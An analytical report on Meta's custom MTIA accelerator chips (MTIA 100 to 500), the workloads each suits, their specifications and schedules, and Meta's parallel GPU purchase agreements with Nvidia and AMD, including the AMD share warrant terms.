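# Meta's in-house MTIA chips and its continued purchases of Nvidia and AMD GPUs

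## Meta's AI workloads and the chips that can run them

Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, runs its AI models on both chips it buys and chips it designs. The chips it buys are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose parallel processors that Nvidia and AMD also sell to other companies. The chips it designs are the MTIA family, short for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. An accelerator is any chip that speeds up AI computation, so GPUs are accelerators too.

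In early 2026 Meta agreed to buy millions of Nvidia GPUs and up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, measured by the electrical power the installed hardware will draw. Within weeks, on 11 March, it announced four new generations of its own MTIA chips. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026), Meta wanted the new chips to reduce its reliance on outside chipmakers and lower its costs, but would still buy chips from other companies. Yee Jiun Song, a vice president of engineering at Meta, told CNBC that the in-house chips give the company more performance for its money, a more diverse supply and some leverage on price, and that it buys from others to keep its options open.

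Much of the apparent conflict between Meta's chip programme and its GPU purchases comes from treating all AI computation as the same. Meta (2026) said it mixes suppliers because there is "no single chip that can meet all the demands" of its work. Meta has an interest in saying this because it has a chip programme to justify, but the claim can be checked against what the different kinds of work require.

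### Four kinds of work

*Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang et al.), a paper by Meta engineers for the 2025 computer-architecture conference ISCA, divides the company's AI work into four categories: training and inference for recommendation models, and training and inference for generative models. Training sets a model's parameters from data, and inference runs the trained model to answer a request. Recommendation models select and rank the posts, videos and advertisements that users see, while generative models produce text or images.

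For most of Meta's history, recommendation made up nearly all of its AI workload. In February 2023 the chief financial officer, Susan Li, acknowledged that "basically all of our AI capacity is going towards ads, feeds and Reels" (Reuters, *Inside Meta's scramble to catch up on AI*, 2023). Two years later, recommendation still made up most of Meta's inference, according to Coburn and colleagues.

Four things can limit a chip's performance: arithmetic speed, usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS); memory capacity, or how much data the chip can hold; memory bandwidth, or how fast that data reaches the arithmetic units; and communication with other chips. Each of the four workloads is limited by a different combination of them.

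Recommendation inference needs a lot of memory but not much arithmetic. About 90% of a typical model at Meta consists of embedding tables, which are large lookup tables that turn an item such as a post identifier into a vector of numbers. Each request reads only a few rows. The chip therefore has to hold tens or hundreds of gigabytes of data, do a modest calculation on a small part of that data, and finish quickly. One important advertising model has to answer 99% of requests within 100 milliseconds.

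Recommendation training reads the same tables but also changes them. Because the tables are too large for a single chip, the chips constantly exchange vectors and corrections, and this communication is a large part of the work. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) describes how MTIA 300, the member of the 2026 family that Meta uses for recommendation training, handles it with network connections built into the chip package and separate engines for exchanging messages.

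Training a large generative model places heavy demands on every hardware resource at once. The model's parameters are mostly ordinary matrices, and a large share of them is used to process each token (a word or fragment of a word), so training requires an enormous amount of arithmetic and thousands of chips working in step. Meta describes large-scale pre-training, the first and longest phase, as the most demanding workload and the one chipmakers typically build mainstream GPUs for.

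Generative inference has two phases with nearly opposite hardware requirements. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can use each parameter it fetches from memory in many multiplications, and arithmetic speed tends to limit performance. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every new token. The arithmetic units then sit idle much of the time because memory bandwidth limits performance.

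Coburn and colleagues ran into exactly this when they tried Llama 2 7B, a small language model with about 7 billion parameters, on the second-generation chip, now called MTIA 200. Prefill met the target of 600 milliseconds to the first token. Decode missed the target of 60 milliseconds for each further token. A rough calculation shows why. At two bytes per parameter the model occupies about 14 gigabytes, and the chip's main memory delivers about 205 gigabytes per second, so a single pass through the parameters takes around 68 milliseconds even if nothing else slows it down. Extra arithmetic units would not have helped. (Splitting the model over several chips or storing the parameters in fewer bits might have, at some cost in communication or precision.)

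The usual remedy is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast but expensive type of memory made of stacked dies placed right beside the processor. In its March 2026 roadmap, Meta ranked HBM bandwidth as the most important factor in generative inference performance. But a chip can run recommendation inference without HBM, as the next example shows.

### One request through the funnel

When someone opens Instagram, the app has to fill an advertising slot. Scoring every available advertisement with the best model would take far too long, so Meta uses a funnel in which a model that needs little computation screens a great many candidates, and increasingly compute-intensive models score the few that remain. Coburn and colleagues give these figures for models in production, where GFLOPS counts billions of operations and a sample is roughly one candidate paired with one user.

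| Stage | Candidates | Model size | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1 million | 50–100 GB | 0.001–0.01 GFLOPS per sample |
| Early-stage ranking | 10,000 | 100–300 GB | 0.01–0.1 GFLOPS per sample |
| Late-stage ranking | 100 | 100–300 GB | 0.2–2 GFLOPS per sample |
| HSTU retrieval | Hundreds of millions | 1 TB | 10 GFLOPS per request |
| HSTU ranking | Similar to ranking above | 2 TB | 80 GFLOPS per request |

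Retrieval cuts the candidates from millions to between 10,000 and 100,000. Each candidate needs so little computation that the accelerator needs very large batches to stay busy, and the bottleneck is often the link to the host processor or the data-centre network. Retrieval also needs the user and advertisement vectors on the same machine, which uses up memory. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) describes a wider funnel for advertising, from tens of millions of candidates to a few thousand, so the counts are best treated as orders of magnitude.

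Early-stage ranking reduces thousands of candidates to hundreds. Memory bandwidth tends to limit this stage, because the model still does little arithmetic for each piece of data it reads.

Late-stage ranking puts the last few hundred candidates in order, and the user sees the top results. First the chip looks up the rows for the user and the advertisement in the embedding tables and combines them. If the tables are too big for one chip, several chips split this work. The results and ordinary numerical inputs, such as age, then pass through layers of matrix multiplication, which produce the prediction. Late-stage ranking has the greatest effect on the quality of the ranking, so Meta's engineers keep making its models larger. These models do between 20 and 2,000 times as much arithmetic per sample as a retrieval model, and the most complex of them is more than 60 times as complex as the simplest.

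The last two rows of the table describe HSTU, a newer kind of model from Meta that treats a user's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. It needs far more computation per request than older recommendation models, and its embedding tables take up a terabyte or more. As recommendation workloads become more demanding, a chip designed around the older models may have too little compute and memory.

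### What a custom chip gives up

A custom chip, also called an application-specific integrated circuit or ASIC, is one that a company designs for its own workloads. Like a GPU, it does many multiplications at once. The main difference is that a GPU can handle a wider range of other work. Nvidia and AMD have to serve many kinds of buyers, so they fill a GPU with general-purpose programmable cores, surround it with HBM and make it large enough for very demanding jobs. A buyer with lighter jobs pays for capacity it doesn't use. A large GPU is a poor fit for some of Meta's recommendation models, which need only 10 million operations per sample and a few gigabytes of memory.

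MTIA 200 is designed for a narrower range of workloads. It has 64 processing elements, each with two small programmable cores and a set of fixed-function units, which are circuits that each do one task efficiently, such as multiplying matrices. Instead of HBM, it has 256 megabytes of SRAM, very fast memory on the chip, backed by up to 128 gigabytes of LPDDR, a cheap low-power memory. The SRAM is about 13 times as fast as the LPDDR, so the design works only if most of the data the chip needs is already in SRAM, as it usually is for recommendation models. Coburn and colleagues found that 40–60% of embedding lookups, and over 95% of memory accesses in the matrix layers, could come from SRAM.

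The tradeoff is that MTIA 200 cannot run large language models or the most complex recommendation models, although the paper is inconsistent about the upper limit. According to one passage, 2 GFLOPS per sample is unattainable, but according to a later one, the chip is expected to handle at least that much.

New types of model can also be difficult to run on MTIA. While Meta was developing MTIA 200, its researchers began to use models whose inputs vary in length from user to user. The chip's fixed-function units did not suit the new operations well, and GPUs could run them more easily because their cores are general-purpose. Meta's engineers got the operations to run on MTIA by using its programmable cores and by using one of the fixed-function units in a way its designers had not planned. This suggests that MTIA is somewhat flexible, but that adapting it takes work. GPU software has had many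 more years to mature, and Meta has too many small and medium-sized models to tune each by hand for another chip. Engineers also design a chip for the workloads they expect, but Meta estimates that it often reaches production two years later, when those workloads may have changed.

How serious these losses are depends on what other chips the company has. Coburn and colleagues write that they did not try to make MTIA 200 support every model at Meta, because that would have moved it away from its best design point, and that GPUs on the open market could run the rest. I think this is the most useful sentence in the paper for understanding Meta's chip choices in 2026.

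 A narrow chip makes sense for Meta only as long as it can also buy broad ones.

Meta still preferred narrow chips after it turned to generative AI. In September 2026, 杨 reported in *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖* that Meta had cancelled a planned chip for both training and inference. Song explained that if such a chip cost about 30% more, the extra cost would be unacceptable in a build-out of several gigawatts.

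Comparisons of this kind use total cost of ownership (TCO), the cost of buying, housing, powering and operating hardware over its lifetime. Performance per TCO is the work done per dollar of that total, usually relative to a GPU. Power is a large enough part of TCO that Meta has sometimes reported performance per watt instead, but the two measures can differ, since a chip that is cheaper to buy than its rival may use just as much electricity. Coburn and colleagues report that MTIA 200 reduced TCO by an average of 44% compared with GPUs.

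### The chips before 2026

Meta was late to adopt GPUs. Until 2022 it ran most of its AI work on central processing units (CPUs), according to a Reuters report based on an internal memo and interviews with 12 people. It had also begun to use its own inference chip. By 2021 this combination was slower and less efficient than a system built around GPUs, which could also run more types of model. Executives cancelled a large-scale rollout of the chip planned for 2022 and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs that year.

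Meta had to overhaul its data centres to move from CPUs to GPUs. GPUs use more power and give off more heat than CPUs, and they have to be placed close together and connected by special networking. The data centres needed 24 to 32 times the networking capacity, along with liquid cooling, and the overhaul added about $4 billion a quarter to Meta's capital spending.

Accounts differ on which chip Meta dropped. Rijo treats it as a predecessor of MTIA, while Joshi, in *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, identifies it as the first MTIA chip. Joshi's version fits the dates better. *MTIA v1*, the May 2023 Meta post that introduced the first MTIA chip, dates its design to 2020, and Coburn and colleagues call that chip experimental.

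That chip, now called MTIA 100, drew only 25 watts. Meta tested it on five recommendation models and found it more efficient than a GPU on those of low and medium complexity, but not on the most complex one. Meta said it had not yet optimised the software for models of that kind. Joshi judged the results mediocre overall.

Reuters reported in February 2024 that the successor, known internally as Artemis, would also do only inference. Meta planned to deploy it as part of a build-up that would give the company computing capacity equal to 600,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, counting chips from all suppliers. Meta was therefore already planning to both build and buy chips two years before the 2026 announcements.

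In April 2024 Meta (2024) presented MTIA 200, a 90-watt chip with about three and a half times the arithmetic speed and twice the SRAM of MTIA 100. It performed three times as well as MTIA 100 on four key models. It was running production models in 16 data-centre regions less than nine months after the first chips came back from the factory. Meta took longer to develop a chip that could train models. It had been planning one since 2022 and, by Rijo's account, began testing one in March 2025. Later that year it agreed to buy Rivos, a start-up that designs processors.

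Meta keeps all of these chips for itself. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but they rent theirs out through their cloud services. Google now also sells its chips, called TPUs, for use on customers' own premises (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*), and Amazon will sell its Trainium chips directly from late 2027 (TechSpot, 2026, *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers*). Meta now uses TPUs in its own data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*).

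Because MTIA has no outside customers, Meta has to recover the cost of designing it from what the company saves by using the chips itself. No one else can rent an MTIA chip and measure it, so nearly all the evidence about its performance comes from Meta's engineers. That could change if Meta starts renting out MTIA chips. Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed in July 2026 that the company was exploring the sale of AI computing capacity, although Meta could sell capacity on its GPUs and still keep MTIA to itself.

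## The four MTIA chips announced in March 2026

MTIA 200 had too little memory bandwidth to run even a small language model at the speed Meta wanted. The four chips Meta announced on 11 March 2026 all use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as their main memory, and the series shifts from recommendation towards generative AI. MTIA 300 trains recommendation models. MTIA 400 is a general chip for both recommendation and generative models. MTIA 450 and MTIA 500 are mainly for generative inference, although Meta expects to use them for other work where needed, including training.

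The new chips also draw far more power than their predecessors. They range from 800 to 1,700 watts, compared with 90 watts for MTIA 200.

The table below gives the specifications Meta published with the announcement. Wccftech's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years* and Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference* both reproduced the same figures. Speeds are theoretical peaks in petaflops (PFLOPS), or quadrillions of operations per second. BF16, MX8 and MX4 are number formats that use 16, about 8 and about 4 bits per number. A scale-up domain is a group of chips joined by links fast enough for them to work almost as one, and the scale-out network connects that group to the rest of the data centre. Meta counts network bandwidth in one direction only, while some other vendors count both, which doubles the figure.

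| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Recommendation training | General | Generative inference | Generative inference |
| Power (W) | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 | 288 | 384–512 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| Peak speed in BF16 (PFLOPS) | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Peak speed in MX8 (PFLOPS) | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
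| Peak speed in MX4 (PFLOPS) | None listed | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| Chips in a scale-up domain | 16 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Scale-up bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Scale-out bandwidth per chip (GB/s) | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Status or plan in March 2026 | In production | Lab tests finished, deployment to follow | Mass deployment in early 2027 | Mass deployment in 2027 |

Other accounts differ slightly from Meta's March table. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave MTIA 500 up to 516 GB of memory, compared with 512 GB in the table. ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), live notes on Meta's talk at the Hot Chips engineering conference, put MTIA 400's HBM bandwidth at 9.4 TB/s instead of 9.2. That looks like a revised figure rather than a typing error, because the same notes list MTIA 400's memory bandwidth as 46 times that of MTIA 200. MTIA 200 has about 205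 GB/s, and 46 times that is 9.4 TB/s. The difference is only 2%, so the calculations below use the March table.

More importantly, the figures in the two right-hand columns were projections when Meta published them in March 2026, because neither MTIA 450 nor MTIA 500 existed as a working chip. The first samples of MTIA 450 arrived in September, when Meta was still finishing the design of MTIA 500. There is still no published test of MTIA 500.

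### From MTIA 300 to MTIA 500

Meta builds all four chips from chiplets, small dies that share a package and that engineers can upgrade separately. MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet, two network chiplets and several stacks of HBM. According to ServeTheHome, Meta chose a 3-nanometre process for the compute die and an older 5-nanometre process for the input and output die. One advantage of chiplets is that only the part that does the arithmetic has to use the newest and most expensive manufacturing.

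The compute die holds 72 processing elements, and Meta includes some spares so that a die with a few defects is still usable. Each element resembles those in MTIA 200, but memory and communication changed more. MTIA 300 has about 30 times the main-memory bandwidth of MTIA 200, and it has 16 message engines. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes the chip as the first in the family optimised for training recommendation models. Meta kept the communication hardware as a foundation for the later chips.

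MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets side by side. ServeTheHome describes eight HBM stacks along their edges, two network chiplets below them, and an SoC (system-on-chip) die above them that connects the package to its host processor. heise online's *Meta's AI accelerators to overtake Nvidia & Co. in 2027* adds that the SoC die carries a control processor for the whole accelerator, and that the network chiplets provide twelve 800-gigabit-per-second connections. Their combined bandwidth is 1.2 terabytes per second, which matches the scale-up bandwidth in Meta's table.

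The second compute chiplet explains only part of the jump in speed. Each chiplet has a working grid of eight by six processing elements plus a spare row, so the package has 96 working elements, a third more than the 72 in MTIA 300. Peak MX8 speed rises fivefold, so most of the gain must come from faster elements, which fits ServeTheHome's report that Meta packed the multiplication circuits more densely.

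MTIA 400 is also the first MTIA chip that Meta presents as a rival to commercial chips on raw performance as well as cost. xpu.pub (2026) compared specifications and found that MTIA 400 had more HBM bandwidth and higher peak speed at both 8 and 4 bits than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and as much memory as the later Blackwell Ultra. These figures come from data sheets, and peak speed does not show how much of that speed a real model can use. MTIA 400 will also spend much of its working life competing with Blackwell's successor, Rubin.

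The series turns to generative AI with MTIA 400, but Meta kept the chip's support for recommendation. ServeTheHome lists two kinds of cache for embedding tables, including one that keeps the most frequently used rows close to the accelerator while the rest of the table is stored elsewhere.

MTIA 450 has twice the HBM bandwidth of MTIA 400, but its MX8 speed is only 17% higher and its memory capacity is the same. At peak speed, MTIA 400 can perform about 650 MX8 operations in the time its HBM takes to deliver one byte, compared with about 380 for MTIA 450, and the lower ratio is better for decode.

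Meta made several other changes to MTIA 450 for generative inference. It raised MX4 speed by 75%, chiefly for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. It added circuits for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, because one step (softmax) had become a bottleneck. The chip can also mix low-precision formats in a single computation without the delay of software conversion. Meta describes MTIA 450 as an evolution of MTIA 400 and does not describe a new chiplet layout for it.

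MTIA 500 has a new layout. Four smaller compute chiplets form a two-by-two square surrounded by HBM, with two network chiplets and an SoC chiplet. Compared with MTIA 450, bandwidth rises by another 50% and MX4 speed by 43%. Meta lists the memory capacity as 384 to 512 GB, possibly because it had not settled on a configuration in March or because it plans more than one. The ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, about 360 MX8 operations per byte, is almost the same as MTIA 450's, so MTIA 500 is best understood as a larger chip of the same kind.

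### The two headline ratios

Meta summed up the series with two numbers: from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, HBM bandwidth rises 4.5-fold and computing speed 25-fold.

The bandwidth figure is simple to reproduce. It rises by 51% from MTIA 300 to MTIA 400, doubles with MTIA 450 and rises by half again with MTIA 500:

1.51 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5

This comparison uses the same measure for MTIA 300 and MTIA 500. Part of the gain comes from building larger chips, since MTIA 500 draws a little over twice as much power as MTIA 300. Bandwidth per watt is almost the same for MTIA 400 as for MTIA 300, then rises with MTIA 450 and MTIA 500 to about 2.1 times the MTIA 300 level.

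Meta calculates the 25-fold rise in speed by dividing MTIA 500's speed in the MX4 format (30 petaflops) by MTIA 300's speed in MX8 (1.2 petaflops). Meta states this in its post, but *Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips* describes a rise from 1.2 to 30 petaflops "in MX4 format", although Meta lists no MX4 speed for MTIA 300.

Using MX8 at both ends, speed rises from 1.2 to 10 PFLOPS, or 8.3-fold. BF16 gives the same ratio, from 0.6 to 5. The switch from MX8 to MX4 on MTIA 500 then supplies another factor of three:

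8.3 × 3 = 25

With 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the gain is 8.3 times, a third of the advertised figure. The step from MTIA 300 to MTIA 400 alone provides a fivefold increase.

The factor of three also has two parts. Halving the number of bits usually lets a chip do about twice as many operations, and on MTIA 400, MX4 is twice as fast as MX8. On MTIA 450 and MTIA 500, MX4 is three times as fast. Meta chose to add the extra factor of 1.5 because it expects inference to use 4-bit arithmetic heavily.

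Whether the format change helps depends on the model. Four bits can represent only 16 values. The MX (microscaling) formats make this more workable by giving each block of numbers a shared exponent, which scales those values to suit the block. The Open Compute Project, an industry hardware standards group, specifies the standard versions, and Meta has added its own data types. Meta says these preserve model quality, but its March post includes no accuracy measurements. Training is usually less tolerant of low precision than inference, and MTIA 400 has a separate 8-bit format for training that shares scaling across 16-by-16 blocks of numbers.

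Even in MX4, MTIA 500 would generate text at most about nine times as fast as MTIA 300, because decode is limited mainly by memory bandwidth. MTIA 500 has 4.5 times the bandwidth, and a 4-bit parameter takes half as long to fetch as an 8-bit one. Prefill could come closer to the full 25-fold improvement.

### One rack for three chips

MTIA 400, 450 and 500 share a chassis, a rack and a network, so Meta can fit each new chip into the same space as the last without designing a new system. This helps Meta aim for a new chip roughly every six months. MTIA 300 doesn't share this system, and its scale-up domains have only 16 chips.

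A full rack holds 72 MTIA 400 chips in 18 trays of four. A switched backplane, a board at the rear of the rack that links the chips through network switches, joins them into one scale-up domain. Each chip can exchange data at 1.2 TB/s within the domain but at only 100 GB/s with the rest of the data centre (scale-out), so it is better to keep a model inside one rack where possible. MTIA 300 has twice as much scale-out bandwidth, which Meta attributes to the chip's small scale-up domain and the needs of recommendation models.

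A rack of 72 MTIA 400 chips has about 20.7 terabytes of HBM. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes up about one terabyte, which is more than three of the chips can hold but a small part of the rack's memory. The rest can hold the working data for many users' conversations or more copies of the model.

Meta has now chosen a single rack for its own chips, though its engineers had earlier been wary of such racks. *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) reports that when Meta bought Nvidia's GB200 systems, it avoided the standard design, which connects 72 GPUs through the backplane of one rack. Its engineers feared that the backplane would be unreliable, so Meta took a version that spread the GPUs over two racks. The cables between the racks turned out to be the greater problem, according to the article, and Meta went back to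 Nvidia's normal configuration for the next generation.

The MTIA 400 system can use air-assisted liquid cooling, in which liquid carries heat from the chips to neighbouring cooling racks that release it into the air. This lets Meta install the chips in older data centres that have no liquid supply. The system can also use a building's liquid supply directly where there is one.

The shared design has to accommodate quite different power loads. The accelerators in a rack draw about 86 kilowatts with MTIA 400 chips and about 122 kilowatts with MTIA 500 chips, not counting host processors, switches and cooling. A site with just enough power and cooling for MTIA 400 racks would need more of both to switch to MTIA 500, even if the chips fit in the same slots.

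The size of MTIA 500's scale-up domain is less certain than it looks in the table. Meta listed 72 chips in March, but ServeTheHome wrote in its Hot Chips notes that MTIA 500 will follow the industry towards domains larger than 72. Both can be true if Meta keeps the rack and links several racks into one domain, though neither source says it will.

### What Broadcom and TSMC do

Meta develops MTIA, which it calls its homegrown family of chips, with Broadcom, an American chip company that also helps other firms design processors. Meta announced an expansion of the partnership in April 2026. Broadcom works on chip design, networking, and the advanced packaging that joins the chiplets and memory. It supplies a platform for building custom accelerators, which it calls XPUs, and the Ethernet technology that connects them. Meta decides what workloads the chips should serve and writes the software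 that runs on them. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the chips.

The agreement includes an initial commitment of more than 1 gigawatt, which Meta describes as the first phase of a multi-gigawatt rollout. Broadcom's support is to run through 2029 and include 2-nanometre chips, although neither detail is in Meta's announcement. Fudzilla, in a supply-chain report, described Arke, Meta's code name for MTIA 450, as a 2-nanometre inference chip. It also named a second design partner, Marvell, which does not appear in Meta's announcement.

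The first phase, at one gigawatt, is much larger than Meta's earlier MTIA deployment. Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips by March 2026, but even a million MTIA 200 chips would draw only 90 megawatts, less than a tenth of the first phase. A full gigawatt could power about 700,000 MTIA 450 accelerators, though the true number would be lower because the rest of the system also needs electricity.

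The partnership brought Meta and Broadcom so close that Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, agreed to leave Meta's board after two years and became an adviser on Meta's chip roadmap instead. Meta could also now depend less on Broadcom. Ma and colleagues point out that Rivos, the start-up Meta acquired for more than $2.5 billion, gave it the ability to manage the manufacturing and testing of its own chips without such a partner. Meta nevertheless expanded the Broadcom agreement within months, so it has chosen to keep Broadcom's help for at least the current series.

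### The schedule since March

In July 2026, Reuters reported on an internal Meta memo about a chip code-named Iris (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026, *Meta to put AI chip into production in September*). According to the memo, Meta would start manufacturing the chip in September, after six weeks of testing that found no major problems. Paul and colleagues called this a sign of momentum in a programme that had floundered for years.

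They did not give Iris's MTIA number but wrote that Meta had unveiled it in March under its technical name, along with three other processors. MTIA 300 was already in production by then. *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid”* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Gestión, identifies MTIA 450 as Arke and MTIA 500 as Astrid. That leaves MTIA 400 as Iris.

*Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Meta received 12 Arke chips from TSMC on 1 September and that their early performance was within 2% to 3% of its simulations. Engineers immediately ran Meta's own models on them, along with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The early results make the MTIA 450 specifications in the table more credible, since a chip that performs as simulated should come close to its projected specifications. However, they compare the chip only with Meta's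 own expectations, not with a GPU.

Song said that the tests had revealed no obvious design flaws but that several months of debugging and optimisation remained, as 杨 reported. Song expected Arke to enter data centres in the first half of 2027. Meta would finish designing Astrid in about a month and install it by the end of 2027, on a larger scale. (Both Abdullahi and 杨 call Arke the third generation of Meta's chips. They are counting from MTIA 300; counting from MTIA 100, it is the fifth.)

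These dates leave more room for delay than the March plan did. Meta had promised mass deployment of MTIA 450 in early 2027, but a chip that begins to arrive in data centres in June would still meet the September target. MTIA 500 is still due in 2027, but late in the year. Meta has not announced a delay and could still meet both original dates.

MTIA 400's schedule gives a rough idea of how long Arke's remaining steps will take. Meta said on 11 March that it had finished testing the chip in its labs, and according to the July memo, manufacturing was to start in September, almost six months later. If Arke needed six weeks of testing and then a similar wait, manufacturing would begin around the start of April 2027. Deployment in the first half of the year would be possible but tight, and early 2027 would be too soon. Meta may well move faster this time because the rack already exists, and 杨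 reported that TSMC was already increasing its output.

Song also said Meta had committed to deploying more than 1 gigawatt of its own chips over the following 12 months, and he expected the pace to increase after that unless the AI market or demand collapsed. Based on the September dates, most of that first gigawatt would have to consist of MTIA 300 and 400 chips and the first batches of MTIA 450, since MTIA 500 will arrive too late. According to the July memo, Meta planned to expand its computing infrastructure from 7 gigawatts in 2026 to 14 in 2027. The periods do not match exactly, but a little over 1 gigawatt would be around a seventh of that increase.

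After Astrid, Meta plans to focus on faster computation and higher throughput, and it may use optical fibre to improve performance further. Ma and colleagues report that Meta will keep the existing MTIA architecture through a later chip, MTIA 600. Meta plans to use technology from Rivos in a separate project, Phoebe, and to send the finished design to the factory in 2028.

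## What Meta has agreed to buy from Nvidia, AMD and others

Even if every MTIA chip arrives on schedule, Meta's own designs will supply only a small part of its growth in computing capacity. Its agreements with other companies, which will have to supply most of the rest, differ greatly in how much they oblige Meta to buy. The best-known figure, 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, is an upper limit.

### Nvidia

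In February 2026 Meta and Nvidia announced a partnership that TechInformed reported includes "millions" of GPUs from the Blackwell and Rubin generations, along with CPUs and networking equipment. The CPUs are mainly Nvidia's Grace. For its successor, Vera, the companies mentioned only the "potential for large-scale deployment in 2027".

The networking equipment is mainly Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet platform for data centres with very large numbers of GPUs. Nvidia had said earlier that Meta would integrate Spectrum switches into its own switch software, the Facebook Open Switching System, so Meta is buying the hardware while keeping control of the software that runs its network.

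Meta (2026) described the deal as a multi-year partnership for training, inference and its "core business". Meta also adopted Nvidia's confidential computing for WhatsApp, which protects users' data while AI features process private messages. But Meta gave no price, end date, minimum purchase or exact number of GPUs, so an outsider can't tell how many of the "millions" it would have to pay for if its plans changed.

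The companies extended the partnership on 26 October. According to Nvidia, Meta "intends" to expand its use of Vera Rubin systems and Vera CPUs, and it "will" deploy Spectrum-X and BlueField-4, a family of chips that speed up networking, storage and security tasks. The wording on Vera is firmer than in February, but it still does not amount to an order, and the companies again gave no quantity. Some of the CPUs will come with the GPUs in any case, because a standard Vera Rubin system has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*).

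Nvidia also agreed to help Meta make Muse faster and cheaper to run. Muse is both a family of AI models and the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026.

### AMD

AMD and Meta announced their agreement on 24 February 2026. AMD (2026) put 6 gigawatts in its headline, while Meta (2026) wrote "up to 6GW". According to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, Meta made a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt. It can buy the other five over several generations of AMD's Instinct GPUs. Tom's Hardware gave 2031 as the date for reaching the full six.

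In place of an obligation to buy the other five gigawatts, Meta has an incentive. AMD issued it a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Fortune (2026) put that at about 10% of the company. The shares vest, or become available to Meta, in tranches:

- The first tranche vests when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt.
- Further tranches vest as Meta's purchases grow, and the whole warrant vests only if they reach 6 gigawatts.
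- AMD's share price also has to pass a series of thresholds, which rise to $600 for the last tranche.
- Before Meta can use any vested tranche, it has to meet other technical and commercial conditions, which the filing does not list.

The warrant expires on 23 February 2031. Meta would pay $1.6 million for all 160 million shares, which would be worth about $34 billion at $214 a share, the price Fintool reported after the announcement, and $96 billion at $600. ABI Research pointed out that AMD had already made a similar arrangement with OpenAI in October 2025, also for 160 million shares at one cent each. The terms may therefore reflect the bargaining power of large buyers more than anything particular to Meta.

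Neither company published a price for the GPUs. Fintool reported a total of up to $60 billion over five years, but according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Wall Street Journal estimated that it could exceed $100 billion. Those totals equal $10 billion and about $17 billion per gigawatt. MarketBeat reported that AMD told investors to expect revenue of "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". That means at least $10 billion per gigawatt, or $60 billion in total.

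The price of a rack also suggests that $60 billion is too low. The GPUs go into Helios, AMD's system of 72 GPUs per rack, and *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives the price of a standard rack as $5 million to $5.5 million. At $10 billion per gigawatt, Meta would get 1,800 to 2,000 racks for each gigawatt, so each rack would have to draw at least 500 kilowatts. That is about 7 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of everything else, or four times the power of an MTIA 500 chip. Even at $17 billion per gigawatt, a rack would have to draw about 300 kilowatts. This is only a rough check, because Meta may well be paying less than the standard price, and part of the price may go to companies other than AMD. Still, the higher estimate is more plausible if Meta buys all 6 gigawatts.

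AMD's description implies that the binding part of Meta's order, one gigawatt, is worth at least $10 billion.

AMD planned to begin shipping in the second half of 2026, although its chief executive, Lisa Su, warned that tight supply could affect the timing, according to ABI Research. On 27 October AMD announced that Helios was "now running at Meta". Dina (2026) explained in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* that this meant Meta had installed the first systems and was testing them, and that AMD expected a broader deployment "in the near future". The first tranche of shares had presumably not vested by then, since it requires a full gigawatt of shipments.

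The agreement also covers CPUs. Meta has already installed millions of AMD's EPYC processors and will be a lead customer for the next two generations, Venice and Verano. The gigawatt figure includes only Instinct GPUs.

### An AMD chip with a third of the memory

The first gigawatt is to use a custom GPU based on AMD's MI450 design and, in AMD's words, "optimized for Meta's workloads". AMD's February announcement and filing don't explain what is different about it. In July, *Meta to use custom AMD Instinct MI400 accelerators with 144GB of HBM4* (Shilov, 2026) described a version for recommendation systems with 144 gigabytes of memory, a third of the usual amount. Mujtaba's figures for the standard rack are consistent with that, since 31 terabytes of HBM shared among 72 GPUs is about 430 gigabytes each. This version is probably the custom GPU in the agreement, but Shilov was relaying a report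 and wrote that Meta would use it only for selected workloads.

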